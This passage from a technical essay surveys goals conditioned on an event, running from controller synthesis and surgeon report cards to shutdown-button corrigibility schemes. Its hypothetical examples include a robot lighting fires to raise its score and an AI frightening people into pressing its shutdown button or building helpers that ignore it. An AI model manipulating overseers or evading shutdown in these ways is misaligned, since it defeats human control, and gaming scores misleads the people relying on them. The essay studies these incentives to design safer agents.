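| Assumptions hold, guarantees kept | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees kept | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The standard column is the material-conditional goal. In the error-resilient column, the controller has a reason to keep its guarantees even when an assumption has failed, but if it can't keep them, it can still raise its score from 0 to 1 by breaking an assumption. In the cooperative column, breaking an assumption always lowers the score if it doesn't change whether the guarantees hold, so the patrolling robot would gain nothing by standing at the door.

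Bloem and colleagues say that the numbers only illustrate an order of preference. A designer who used them as utilities would have to choose their spacing carefully. Suppose the controller has a chance *q* of keeping its guarantees if it leaves the assumptions alone, and is certain to keep them if it breaks one. Leaving the assumptions alone is worth 0.25 + 0.75*q*, and breaking one is worth 0.75, so the cooperative controller would still break an assumption whenever *q* was below two thirds.

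The paper sets out four demands on a good controller, and the standard formula meets only the first:

- **Be correct:** keep the guarantees if the assumptions hold.
- **Don't be lazy:** keep them as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- **Never give up:** if no strategy works against every environment, use one that works against some.
- **Cooperate:** where possible, allow or help the environment to satisfy the assumptions.

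An air traffic controller built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once shows why laziness matters. If one plane too many arrives, the standard formula allows the controller to stop serving planes altogether. It could instead respond a little more slowly, or ignore only the extra plane. It might even manage all the planes if they don't all signal an emergency at the same time, and a controller that never gives up would try to. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches and found none that met all four demands.

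### Adding "and the assumptions hold"

The obvious fix is to require that the assumptions hold as well as the guarantees. The effect depends on where the designer puts the extra clause.

Adding the assumptions to the "then" part of the formula has no effect. "If the assumptions hold, then the guarantees and the assumptions hold" is true in exactly the same cases as "If the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold", including those in which the robot has made the assumptions false.

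Replacing "imply" with "and" gives a conjunctive goal. The robot must now patrol both rooms *and* ensure that the door is open again and again. But the robot doesn't operate the door, which is why the designer wrote that condition as an assumption. If whoever operates the door leaves it shut, the robot fails, whatever its controller does. Since the tool accepts only controllers that succeed against every possible environment, it will report that none exists.

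When the controller *can* force the assumptions to hold, the "and" formula has a solution, but that solution may be undesirable. A robot with an arm could wedge the door open permanently, which would satisfy the formula even if it was a fire door.

Another way to make "and" work is to let the tool design the environment too, so that robot and door fit together. Bloem and colleagues object that this produces one particular environment, which is right only if the assumptions list everything the rest of the system has to do. The controller is also guaranteed to work only with that environment. In their example, one process must keep sending a signal and another must repeat each signal one step later. A tool that designs both might have the sender signal every third step and the receiver count to three. If an engineer later replaces the sender with one that signals every second step, which its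 specification allows, the receiver fails. A receiver that listened for the signal would have worked with either sender.

Designers want a controller that does not itself cause the assumptions about the environment to fail. This is weaker than requiring the assumptions to hold.

### Levels of cooperation

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* makes this precise by distinguishing two things a controller can do. It can *enforce* a statement, making it true whatever the environment does. Or it can keep the statement *possible*, so that at every moment, whatever has happened so far, the environment can still continue in a way that makes the statement true.

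Bloem and colleagues apply these two ideas to the assumptions, the guarantees and their combinations. This gives 128 possible requirements, but many are equivalent, leaving 14 distinct levels (not counting the empty requirement, which every controller meets). Six of the 14 enforce the original formula.

Their example is a contract for computer repairs. Whenever the customer's computer breaks, the provider promises that it will eventually either deliver a new one or have a technician fix it and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that every traffic blockade on the way eventually clears and that a technician who can reach the computer and works on it will eventually fix it. The contract doesn't mention that the provider is able to block the road itself. All of these behaviours satisfy "assumptions imply guarantees":

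| Provider's behaviour | Enforces the guarantees | Keeps the assumptions possible |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road and sends nothing | no | no |
| Leaves the road open and sends a technician with supplies | no | yes |
| Blocks the road but keeps delivering new computers | yes | no |
| Leaves the road open and keeps delivering new computers | yes | yes |

The last behaviour is better than the other three. The hierarchy doesn't rank sending a technician on an open road against delivering computers on a blocked one, because the first is better for the assumptions and the second for the guarantees, so the designer has to choose between them. No behaviour enforces both the guarantees and the assumptions, because the provider can't clear a blockade that somebody else has caused.

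The synthesis procedure builds a controller that reaches the highest level available and moves up if the environment's behaviour later makes a higher one possible. In the worst case, its running time is doubly exponential, growing like 2^(2^*n*), where *n* is the length of the specification. Standard synthesis has the same worst case for specifications in linear temporal logic, the usual language for statements with "always" and "eventually". In practice, the cooperative version can take longer and produce larger controllers, and Ehlers and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding for robots.

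### Environmentally friendly synthesis

The GR(1) class is less expressive but requires much less computation. Its specifications combine rules about individual steps, such as "never move into an occupied cell", with goals that the controller or its environment must reach again and again. Majumdar and colleagues use this class and add one requirement, *non-conflictingness*: after any finite stretch of time, the environment must still be able to meet all of its recurring goals.

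Their main example is a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows at both ends, so robots can cross between rows only in the middle column. One robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners again and again. A second robot, which the controller treats as a moving obstacle, has to visit the lower left and upper right. The robots start in the two bottom corners, move one cell at a time and can't share a cell.

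The first robot needs the other robot to leave the middle column from time to time, so the specification assumes that the other robot keeps reaching its corners. The standard algorithm's controller waits until the other robot has gone up, then moves to the lower left corner and stays there. The other robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption fails. The new algorithm's controller also waits for the other robot to go up, but then follows it into the middle, waits until it has reached the upper right, and goes up and across to its own corner. It does the same in reverse on the way down.

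No formula about what happens in the maze could replace the extra requirement. In one possible history, the other robot never leaves the lower left and the first robot waits in the lower right forever. This history could come from a considerate controller, which would have let the other robot pass if it had moved, or from one that would have taken the lower left corner as soon as the other robot left it. A formula about what happens depends only on the history, so it cannot distinguish the two controllers.

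Both algorithms work backwards from the robot's next goal, collecting positions from which the robot can force its way closer to the goal and positions in which it may wait for the other robot. The standard algorithm accepts a waiting position even if nothing could ever end the wait, so sitting in the other robot's corner counts as waiting. The new algorithm accepts a waiting position only if some sequence of moves by the two robots leads from it towards the goal. This adds a fourth loop to the standard algorithm's three nested loops. The new algorithm also requires every route through the robot's goals to pass through the other robot's goals. Where this isn't so, Majumdar and colleagues add the missing goals after "imply", which doesn't change what the formula means.

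Even with the extra loop, the new algorithm's worst-case number of steps grows with the square of the number of positions, as the standard algorithm's does. In the maze experiments the new algorithm was about ten times slower. For a maze of 3 by 20 cells, it took 201 seconds and produced a controller with 5,799 states, while the standard algorithm took 21 seconds and produced a blocking controller with 64 states. Majumdar and colleagues remark that a controller's speed and size are immaterial if it wins only by making the assumptions false.

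Ehlers and colleagues had already modified GR(1) synthesis with a similar aim. Their controllers alternate between the robot's goals and the environment's, and give the environment a chance to reach each of its goals. On a 32-by-32 maze with a door, synthesis took 464 seconds instead of 28.

Keeping the assumptions possible to satisfy may still not be enough in a real environment. If the other robot has to return to the lower left to recharge before going on to the upper right, the considerate controller can block it by leaving only the direct route open. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement presupposes a "maximally flexible" environment.

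Non-conflictingness also protects all recurring conditions equally, including those nobody wants. If a designer wrote "fires break out again and again" as an assumption for the fire robot, a non-conflicting controller would always have to leave fires possible, so it couldn't fireproof the building. Khan and Lespérance's ban on preventing the condition likewise protected an unwanted condition when that condition was the return of a defective item. Non-conflictingness suits assumptions about what other people or machines are trying to do, which is the use its designers intended.

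### Assumptions as strategies

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesis under Assumptions*, trace the mistake back to what designers accept as an assumption. Designers usually treat an assumption as a set of histories, which depend on what both the agent and the environment do. Aminof and colleagues define it as a non-empty set of environment *strategies*, which are rules for responding to anything the agent might do. The agent has to reach its goal against every strategy in the set.

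On this definition, a formula can serve as an assumption only if the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the agent does. The agent has to consider only environments that use such a strategy, so it can't falsify the assumption.

The assumptions about the door fail this test. If the robot stays next to the door for ever, the environment cannot open the door again and again while also keeping it closed whenever the robot is there. The designer has to weaken the assumptions, for example to "the door is open again and again unless the robot eventually stays beside it for good". The environment can satisfy this by opening the door whenever the robot is elsewhere. Under the weaker assumptions, a robot that stays at the door does not make any of them false, so it fails at its task.

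Ehlers and colleagues thought designers would struggle to find this kind of exception, but here a tool can at least detect that one is missing, by swapping the roles and checking whether the environment has a winning strategy. In their 2014 paper, Bloem and colleagues mention an earlier proposal for the same check and call the condition rather strong. The maze specification fails it, for instance, because the other robot can't reach its corners if the first one sits in them.

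Once an assumption passes the check, existing tools can be used to find a controller. Aminof and colleagues show that any controller that satisfies "assumptions imply guarantees" also reaches its goal against every strategy in the set. Some controllers that reach the goal against all these strategies don't satisfy the implication, but a controller of one kind exists if and only if one of the other kind does.

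The definition protects only environments that follow a strategy in the set, though. Suppose a pilot could keep the commands well behaved whatever forces the stabiliser added, but in fact overreacts to some of them. The assumption passes the check, but this pilot isn't following a permitted strategy, so a stabiliser that provokes the pilot into overreacting still counts as correct.

### Work since 2025

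Controllers that win only by falsifying the assumptions are still a problem. *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints* (2025), which proposes a more efficient way to synthesise controllers, calls the problem "well-known" and leaves a game that avoids it for future work.

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) addresses assumptions that fail while the controller is running, after which a standard controller may do anything. Its method learns weaker assumptions that are consistent with what has just happened, then searches for guarantees the controller can still keep. In several case studies, this worked better than dropping the violated assumptions and any guarantees that had become impossible. The method responds to the demand that a controller not be lazy, but it doesn't by itself stop the controller from causing the violation.

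In the doctoral thesis *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nayak (2026) computes assumptions instead of asking the designer to write them. They are meant to allow every cooperative behaviour by the other parties that would let the controller meet its specification, so that the controller doesn't rely on one particular kind of help. Several controllers can then negotiate contracts that state what each will do for the others. Nayak also applies the method to robots that work with people. These robots cooperate when they can and ask for cooperation only when they need it. Such a robot on patrol could ask someone to open the door, which would make its assumption more likely to hold, though the person could still refuse.

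## Scoring only the cases where the condition holds

A day without fires counts as a success under the material-conditional goal and as a failure under the conjunctive goal. A designer who wants neither result could leave those days out and score the robot on the share of fires it puts out. Football fans judge goalkeepers similarly, by the share of shots they save, so a match in which the other side never shoots doesn't count against a keeper.

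Such a score is a conditional expectation, an average that counts only the cases in which P holds. If a rescue is worth 1 and a blaze 0, the average for an action *a* is

$$E_a(\text{score} \mid P) = \frac{\Pr\nolimits_a(P \text{ and } Q)}{\Pr\nolimits_a(P)} = q$$

The score no longer depends on the fallback value or on *p*, the probability of a fire. If the robot's pumps work nine times out of ten, it scores 0.9 whether the building has one fire a year or one a day, so it gains nothing from a fire as such. But unlike Bradley's conditional desirability, which takes the fire as given, this average depends on which fires occur, and the robot may be able to choose them.

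### Easy fires and hard fires

Suppose the robot puts out 95% of easy fires, such as burning paper in an office, and 40% of hard ones, such as a fire inside a wall. In an ordinary year the building has five of each. The figures below are long-run averages per year:

| What the robot does | Easy fires | Hard fires | Put out | Not put out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the risks alone | 5 | 5 | 6.75 | 3.25 | 67.5% |
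| Prevents the hard fires | 5 | 0 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 95% |
| Lights 40 more easy ones | 45 | 5 | 44.75 | 5.25 | 89.5% |
| Prevents four easy ones | 1 | 5 | 2.95 | 3.05 | 49.2% |

The manager would be delighted if the robot prevented the hard fires. But if it can't do that, it can raise its score by 22 points by lighting easy fires until they make up nine in ten of all fires. The building then has five times as many fires, and the robot fails to put out two more of them a year. Preventing easy fires makes the building slightly safer but lowers the robot's score by 18 points. If the frayed cable tends to cause easy fires, the robot has a reason to leave it alone.

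An extra fire raises the average if the robot's chance of putting it out is better than its average so far, and lowers it otherwise. So this way of scoring still involves a fallback value. In the earlier formula for expected utility, *f* + *p*(*q* − *f*), let *f* be the best conditional average the robot can achieve by any plan. No plan then has a *q* above *f*, so none can score more than *f*, and the plan with the best average scores exactly *f*. A robot that maximises the average therefore acts like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose fallback value is its best achievable average. That value depends on what the robot can do, and the programmer no longer chooses it.

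A robot that prevents every fire has a score of zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The designer can assign a number to this case, but that number is again a fallback value. The designer can instead rule out plans that leave no chance of a fire, but then the robot must keep some risk of fire in the building. If it has a 99% chance of putting out a small fire in a metal bin under a sprinkler, its best plan is to light that fire and prevent all others.

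### Abandoning the games that go badly

Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, studied this kind of average in Markov decision processes. In these models, a decision-maker moves from state to state, and each action earns a reward and leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A scheduler is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. In the simplest version of the problem, the conditional expected reward is the total reward collected on the way to a goal state, averaged over only the runs that reach it. The aim is to maximize this average over schedulers that have some chance of reaching the goal, since it is undefined for the rest.

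They had in mind questions like how much repairs could cost on average, given that a certain failure occurs. An imaginary scheduler that steers towards the most expensive failures gives a useful upper bound on that average, but it is less suitable as a model of how a robot should behave.

One of their examples works as a game. The player tosses a coin, and on heads she gets *r* points and finishes. On tails she has no points, and she can either finish or take a risk, as often as she likes. Each risk has an even chance of adding a point and an even chance of ending the game unfinished. Only finished games count. If she plans to take *n* risks after tails and then finish, her average is

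$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\,r + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2^n}\,n}{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2^n}} = r + \frac{n - r}{2^n + 1}$$

which is highest when *n* is *r* + 2. Suppose *r* is 4. Finishing at once after tails gives an average of 2, and taking six risks gives about 4.03. She gets that higher average by failing to finish 63 out of every 64 games that start with tails.

If unfinished games scored zero, she would do best to take one or two risks and then stop. Either plan would average 2.25 points per game started, while the six-risk plan would average only about 2.05.

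She takes so many risks because an unfinished game drops out of the average, which is as good for her as scoring the average, 4.03. At five points, she can finish with 5 or take an even chance between reaching 6 and leaving the game unfinished. The gamble is worth 5.015, so she takes it. At six points, the gamble is worth about 5.5, so she stops.

Baier and colleagues point out three ways in which this differs from maximising an ordinary expected reward. First, the player needs a counter, because the right choice depends on how many risks she has already taken. In the standard problem, where every scheduler is certain to reach the goal, a rule that looks only at the current state is enough. Second, her choice after tails depends on *r*, although she can no longer win those points. Third, the best average can be infinite. If every game started with tails, a plan of *n* risks would average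 *n* points over the finished games, so adding a risk would always raise the average, even as the share of games that finished approached zero.

These differences make the best plan harder to compute. A linear program with one variable per state solves the standard problem. For the conditional version, Baier and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm. They also prove that even deciding whether the best average exceeds a given number is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists regard as strong evidence that no fast general method exists.

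### Report cards for heart surgeons

Surgeons can be scored in a similar way. In December 1990, New York's Department of Health began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and from 1992 it published rates for individual surgeons too. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Here the condition is that a surgeon operates, and the target is that the patient survives. A patient the surgeon turns away isn't counted in the death rate.

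Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. A similar adjustment for the fire robot would compare its results with the expected 95% or 40%, so the robot would no longer gain from changing the mix of fires. But Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) argue in *Is More Information Better?* that doctors are likely to know more about their patients than even a detailed database does, so they can still pick patients who are healthier than their records indicate. Similarly, if bin fires count as easy fires, the robot can beat the expected 95% by lighting them, because it puts out 99% of them.

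Dranove and colleagues tested whether this happened by comparing trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states between 1987 and 1994. They used records of elderly patients from Medicare, the federal insurance programme. One group had received bypass surgery, which is usually elective, so surgeons can decline to perform it. The other group had been admitted with heart attacks, and hospitals have little ability to select these patients. The researchers measured earlier illness by each patient's hospital spending and days in hospital over the previous year.

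After the report cards came in, bypass patients' earlier illness fell by about 4–5% relative to other states, depending on the measure. Heart-attack patients showed no such fall, so the change wasn't due to the elderly population with heart disease becoming healthier. Heart-attack patients also became more likely to have a bypass within a year, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of 13.1%, but the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before.

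Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point among bypass patients, so the report cards would look like a success if only those patients were counted. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, however, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks also rose. Deaths in this group rose in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Dranove and colleagues also found a benefit, because teaching hospitals took on more of the sicker patients, but they concluded that the report cards did harm overall, at least in the short run.

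Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. They saw no sign that elderly patients were losing access to surgery, and reported that patients' risk before surgery had been rising. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall in deaths when they looked only at bypass patients, but attributed it to the shift towards healthier ones.

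Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. A hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, a tenth of its usual number, in the year after the state first identified it as having high mortality. These were all lower-risk patients, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the hospital were turning away difficult cases. Its risk-adjusted death rate also fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8% before. This is good evidence that poorly rated hospitals didn't respond mainly by avoiding sicker patients. It is weaker evidence against selection in general, because a comparison between New York hospitals can't detect a change that all of them made at once.

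Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality*, studied a short period in Pennsylvania when hospitals already had a reason to select patients but patients couldn't yet see the report cards. The report cards reduced deaths among bypass patients by only 0.05 percentage points, which they interpret as a sign that hospitals neither selected patients nor improved their care. That inference is less direct than measuring how ill the patients were.

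*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 66% of cardiac surgeons in New York said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state didn't publish results for torn-aorta operations. Leivaditis and colleagues call risk aversion the most consistently documented side effect of public reporting, but think reporting has modestly improved outcomes. So some surgeons probably did avoid high-risk patients, but it is still unclear how many patients this affected and whether it outweighed the improvements in care.

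One obvious way to change the score is to leave out the hardest cases. Some authorities have stopped counting very high-risk patients who are in shock after a heart attack, and Leivaditis and colleagues report that this made surgeons less likely to avoid risky cases. It works because surgeons want to save these patients anyway. But if the manager stopped counting hard fires, the robot would have no reason to put them out.

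Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. A hospital would then be scored on all its heart-attack patients, including those it decided not to operate on. This replaces the condition with one that the hospital can't easily influence. The manager can't use this fix as easily, because the robot can influence nearly any kind of fire.

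### Managing the news

The same score can be applied to a shutdown button, where P is that the button stays unpressed. An AI that judges its plans only by the cases in which nobody presses the button can gain by choosing when people press it. The score looks tempting because it seems to give the AI no reason to care about presses.

Suppose the AI's project is equally likely to go well, which is worth 10, or to suffer a setback, which is worth 2. If people press the button at random, the cases where it isn't pressed average 6, however often they press it. If the AI instead frightens people into pressing the button whenever there is a setback, the button stays unpressed only when the project has gone well, so the average is 10. If people press it after only four in five setbacks, the average is (0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.6, or about 8.7.

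The AI acts to make an unpressed button good news about the project, but the project fails just as often as before. Decision theorists call this sort of thing "managing the news." The player in the coin-tossing game does something similar when she raises her average by removing most of the low scores from it.

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the problem in terms of beliefs. An AI that in effect treats button presses as impossible has an incentive to terrify its user into pressing the button after every setback, because setbacks that always lead to a press then seem impossible too. According to a footnote, some clever proposals for a safe button have had this fault.

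The incentive also depends on when the AI decides what to do. Once a setback has happened and the AI knows about it, every case still possible includes a setback, and those in which nobody presses the button are worth 2 whatever the AI does. An AI that reconsiders at each step, counting only what can still happen, therefore gains nothing by frightening anyone at that point. The incentive applies to an AI that chooses a whole plan in advance and sticks to it, or one that can set up a device beforehand, such as an alarm that goes off when the project fails.

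People disagree about how far this applies to existing systems. One commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a blog post that reprints the passage about the button, argues that problems of this kind hardly matter for the behaviour of today's language-model agents. Whether or not that is right, the calculation holds for any agent that maximises this average.

The trick works only because the AI treats the unpressed button as evidence about its project. If the AI instead evaluated how the project would go with the button disconnected, setbacks would be as likely as ever, and it would gain nothing by frightening people.

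## Compensating the agent or treating the condition as fixed

Researchers have developed two standard ways to make an AI indifferent to whether people press its shutdown button. One is to have the AI act as if the button were disconnected. The other is to compensate it for whatever it would lose if the button were pressed.

In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues introduced the word *corrigible* for AI systems that accept correction from people. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, summarises what they required of an AI with a shutdown button. Its utility function should:

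- make it shut down if somebody presses the button;
- give it no incentive to prevent a press;
- give it no incentive to cause one;
- let it build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too;
- otherwise make it pursue its normal goal.

Here P is the press and Q is the shutdown. The first requirement is a conditional goal, and the next two rule out any incentive to cause or prevent the press.

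A simulation by Holtman shows how hard it is to choose a constant that meets them. An AI runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns it 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses it 2 points after that. Each electric car always earns it 1 point. If the AI does nothing, people press the button after six steps, but it can divert a tenth of its production into lobbying for an earlier or later press. With these rewards, it lobbies for a later press. If electric cars earn 2 points after the press, it doesn't lobby, and if they earn 3, it lobbies for an earlier press. The designers would have to find the right number before starting the AI, because it could lobby to influence any number they chose later.

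### Paying the difference

Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference*, which dates from 2010, avoids this by having the AI work out the balance itself at the moment of the press. Let N be the utility that the AI expects from its present situation if nobody presses the button, and let S be what it expects from shutting down. When somebody presses the button, the AI receives S plus a compensation C, which equals N − S. If *p* is the probability of a press, its expected utility is

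$$EU = p\,(S + C) + (1-p)\,N = p\,N + (1-p)\,N = N$$

The AI's expected utility no longer depends on the probability of a press, so the AI gains nothing by changing that probability. After the press, C is fixed, so the AI can do better only by raising S, which means shutting down properly.

In the earlier example, shutting down was worth 10, and the AI's work was worth 10 one day and then 12 or 7 the next. The compensation is 0 on the first day and 2 or −3 on the second, so nobody has to keep adjusting a constant. It makes up for any loss from shutting down and takes away any gain. N has to be the AI's actual prospects, including any setback. If the designer used an average over the cases where nobody presses the button, the AI could again manage the news.

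It also matters when the compensation is calculated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that sets the reward for shutting down equal to what the AI expects from carrying on once it has reached the place where people can press the button. At that point, being shut down is as good for the AI as carrying on, but it may be worse than never having gone there, so the AI can still have a reason to take another route.

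An example from an online discussion applies compensation to a person. Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge, and he earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a radio transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay is adjusted so that he expects the same total as before. Suppose someone presses it at ten o'clock, when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral. He was expecting £100, but reaching the cathedral earns only £90, so the adjustment adds £10. If the cathedral had been 12 minutes away, the adjustment would have subtracted £8. Because he expects the same pay either way, Bob has no reason to cause or prevent a button press.

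He also has no reason to get ready. Suppose he could have taken a route that is one minute slower to the bridge but passes near the cathedral. At ten o'clock, his position would be one of these:

| Route | Minutes to bridge | Minutes to cathedral | Earned at cathedral | Adjustment | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20 | 30 | £90 | +£10 | £100 |
| Near both | 21 | 10 | £110 | −£11 | £99 |

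The second route gets Bob to the cathedral 20 minutes sooner, but the adjustment cancels that benefit without making up for the lost minute. Bob therefore takes the direct route even if he is certain that Alice will press the button, and he won't spend any time preparing for the switch.

The fire robot would neglect its pumps for the same reason. If a fire always comes with compensation that makes up the difference between *q* and *f*, raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the compensation by 0.05. The robot gains nothing by testing its pumps, so it skips the test if testing takes any effort. Once a fire has started, it does its best with the pumps it has.

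If the manager based the payment on a fixed success rate instead, the robot would want better pumps, but having them would again give it a reason to start fires. Compensation keeps the robot indifferent to fires only by cancelling everything that would make a fire go better or worse for it, including the benefit of preparation.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list three weaknesses of utility indifference. The AI needn't maintain equipment it uses only for shutdown, so it could let a factory robot's emergency brake rust. It needn't ensure it receives the correct instruction. And it may build helpers that ignore the button, because the compensation offsets any effect they have on its shutdown.

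Holtman claims to have solved the problem of helpers. He describes a compensated agent and proves that it meets all five requirements in a large class of model worlds, though not in worlds with forces hostile enough to break its safety features. He also mentions a later case in which an agent met every requirement but was still less corrigible than people would want. The 2015 paper also gave a broader, informal description, in which the AI does not manipulate or deceive its programmers and repairs a broken shutdown button, or at least reports it. Carey and Everitt found that no algorithm up to 2023 satisfied that whole description.

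### Holding the probability of P fixed

The second kind of repair leaves the utilities alone and changes how the agent predicts the results of its actions. When it evaluates an action, it treats the condition as something the action can't affect. For the fire robot, the designer could take the risk in an ordinary idle day, 1%, and use it to score everything the robot might do:

$$\text{score} = f + 0.01\,(q - f)$$

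Lighting a fire or emptying the building no longer raises the score, but better pumps still do, because *q* remains in the formula. Carey and Everitt call this approach causal indifference and say it improves on compensation because the agent prepares to follow a shutdown instruction and avoids building helpers that would ignore one.

Now suppose the robot can install a more powerful pump that leaks fuel beside the boiler. The pump raises the chance of putting out a fire from 90% to 92%, and the leak raises the daily risk of fire from 1% to 50%. With the manager's utilities of 0 for a quiet day, −20 for a rescue and −100 for the loss of the building, the options compare as follows. The figures are gains over sitting idle, and one unit is $1,000 a day:

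| Action | Manager's utilities | With compensation | Fire risk held at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the pumps (*q* rises to 0.95) | +0.04 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Light a fire | −27.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove all fire risk | +0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Install the leaking pump | −12.92 | 0 | +0.016 |

A robot that holds the fire risk fixed installs the leaking pump, because it counts a benefit of $16 a day and ignores a cost of nearly $13,000. The chance of losing the building on a given day rises from one in a thousand to one in twenty-five. The robot doesn't intend these fires by the test of intention that Ward and colleagues proposed, since they are a side effect of wanting a better pump.

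The general method behind this kind of score comes from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). The designer marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The paper's main example is a person's political beliefs. The designer also chooses a default action. The agent evaluates any other action by calculating its results as usual, but with the delicate part set to what it would have been after the default action. For example, a recommender scored on the clicks predicted from its users' original opinions has no incentive to change those opinions.

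Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent may still change the delicate part by accident, so they also require that part to be *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which comes apart if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. People's beliefs may be stable in this sense, since most people can think for themselves under influences from many directions, but a building full of solvents is not. It also isn't hard to write a reward that accounts for fires, so the manager doesn't need this method and would do better to give the robot the manager's own utilities.

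The method also needs a good model of causes. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these effects once they extend beyond a single time step, because nobody observes a world in which a recommender chooses a different article but the reader's opinions develop as if it hadn't.

### A bar that hands out its own wristbands

A designer can also swap the condition for a related one that the agent can't influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot at a concert venue. At the door, it gives wristbands to people it takes to be adults. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a point for serving anyone with a wristband and loses one for serving anyone without. Half of the visitors are adults, and judging by appearance is right two times in three. The robot loses a point each time it asks for identification.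 Staff randomly check 1% of the visitors it doesn't ask, correct any mistakes, and deduct a point from the robot for each one.

If a visitor looks underage, refusing a wristband is worth 0 to the robot on average. Handing one over almost guarantees a sale and carries an expected penalty of less than 0.01, so it is worth about 0.99. The robot therefore gives everybody a wristband, because the goal "serve people who have wristbands" has given it a reason to put wristbands on people.

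Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change its probability. One of their remedies replaces the condition "the visitor has a wristband" with "the visitor would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification". The robot can't change whether the new condition is true, because that depends only on the visitor's age. With this condition, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults.

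This works well at the bar, where the wristband is only a sign of age, but badly for a shutdown button. If the AI responds to whether people *would* have pressed the button had it done nothing all day, it will ignore a real press provoked by something it did at noon. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about conditions meant to give people actual control.

For those they suggest a second remedy, which makes the reward depend on cases already outside the agent's influence. At the bar, only visitors whom staff check at random would count, and the robot would gain a point for serving a drink to an adult and lose one for serving a minor. The robot can't tell in advance whom staff will check, so it has to treat everyone as if they might be checked.

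### Two subagents with a veto

John Wentworth and David Lorell apply the idea of a fixed condition to the button in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. They imagine an AI that acts once, observes whether somebody has pressed its button, then acts again. The AI contains two subagents. The first pursues the normal goal and plans as though the button will stay unpressed whatever anybody does. The second pursues shutdown and plans as though the button will be pressed whatever anybody does. Either can veto an action, in which case the AI takes some default action.

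Suppose the AI could build a helper before the button is settled, and the two subagents value its options like this:

| First action | Normal goal, button unpressed | Shutdown goal, button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 5 | 5 |
| Build a helper that can't be stopped | 20 | 0 |
| Build a helper that obeys the button | 15 | 6 |

The second subagent vetoes the unstoppable helper, and both accept the obedient one. They also bargain over the second step. The first promises to give up all control if the button is pressed, and it expects to lose nothing by this. The second promises to give up all control if the button is not pressed. So the AI pursues shutdown after a press. Both subagents plan as though nothing could affect the button, so neither sees a reason to manipulate it, although Wentworth and Lorell say they are least confident about this claim.

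The proposal has the same weakness as the leaking pump example. A commenter asked whether the second subagent would veto removing the button and was told that it wouldn't, because it assumes the button is pressed in any case. The first subagent has no reason to remove the button for its own sake, but neither subagent would object to removing it if its wiring were in the way of a new shelf. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their AI isn't trying to keep the button working or the operators alive.

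Another commenter noticed that the AI would take bad bets. Suppose somebody offers to pay it £20 if the button's state doesn't match what people do, in return for £1 if it does. The AI thinks there is a 10% chance that a person will push the button. The first subagent expects the button to stay up even if someone pushes it, so it values the bet at 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = £1.10. The second expects the button to go down even if nobody touches it, so it values the bet at £17.90. Both therefore accept a bet that the AI almost always loses. The proposed patch is to add a third subagent that uses the real probabilities and cares only about winning such bets, but nobody in the discussion could say whether this would bring back an incentive to influence the button.

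A third objection is that the second subagent might veto a good investment, such as an action that loses 1 now and returns 10 in every later step, because it expects a shutdown before any return arrives. The reply was that this subagent has its own utility function, which need not count that loss. That is right, but someone must then design a shutdown goal that tolerates ordinary business expenses and still forbids unstoppable helpers. The shutdown goal must also rank something above the default action, because if doing nothing is already the best outcome for the second subagent, it will veto everything.

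### Training an AI that can't affect the press

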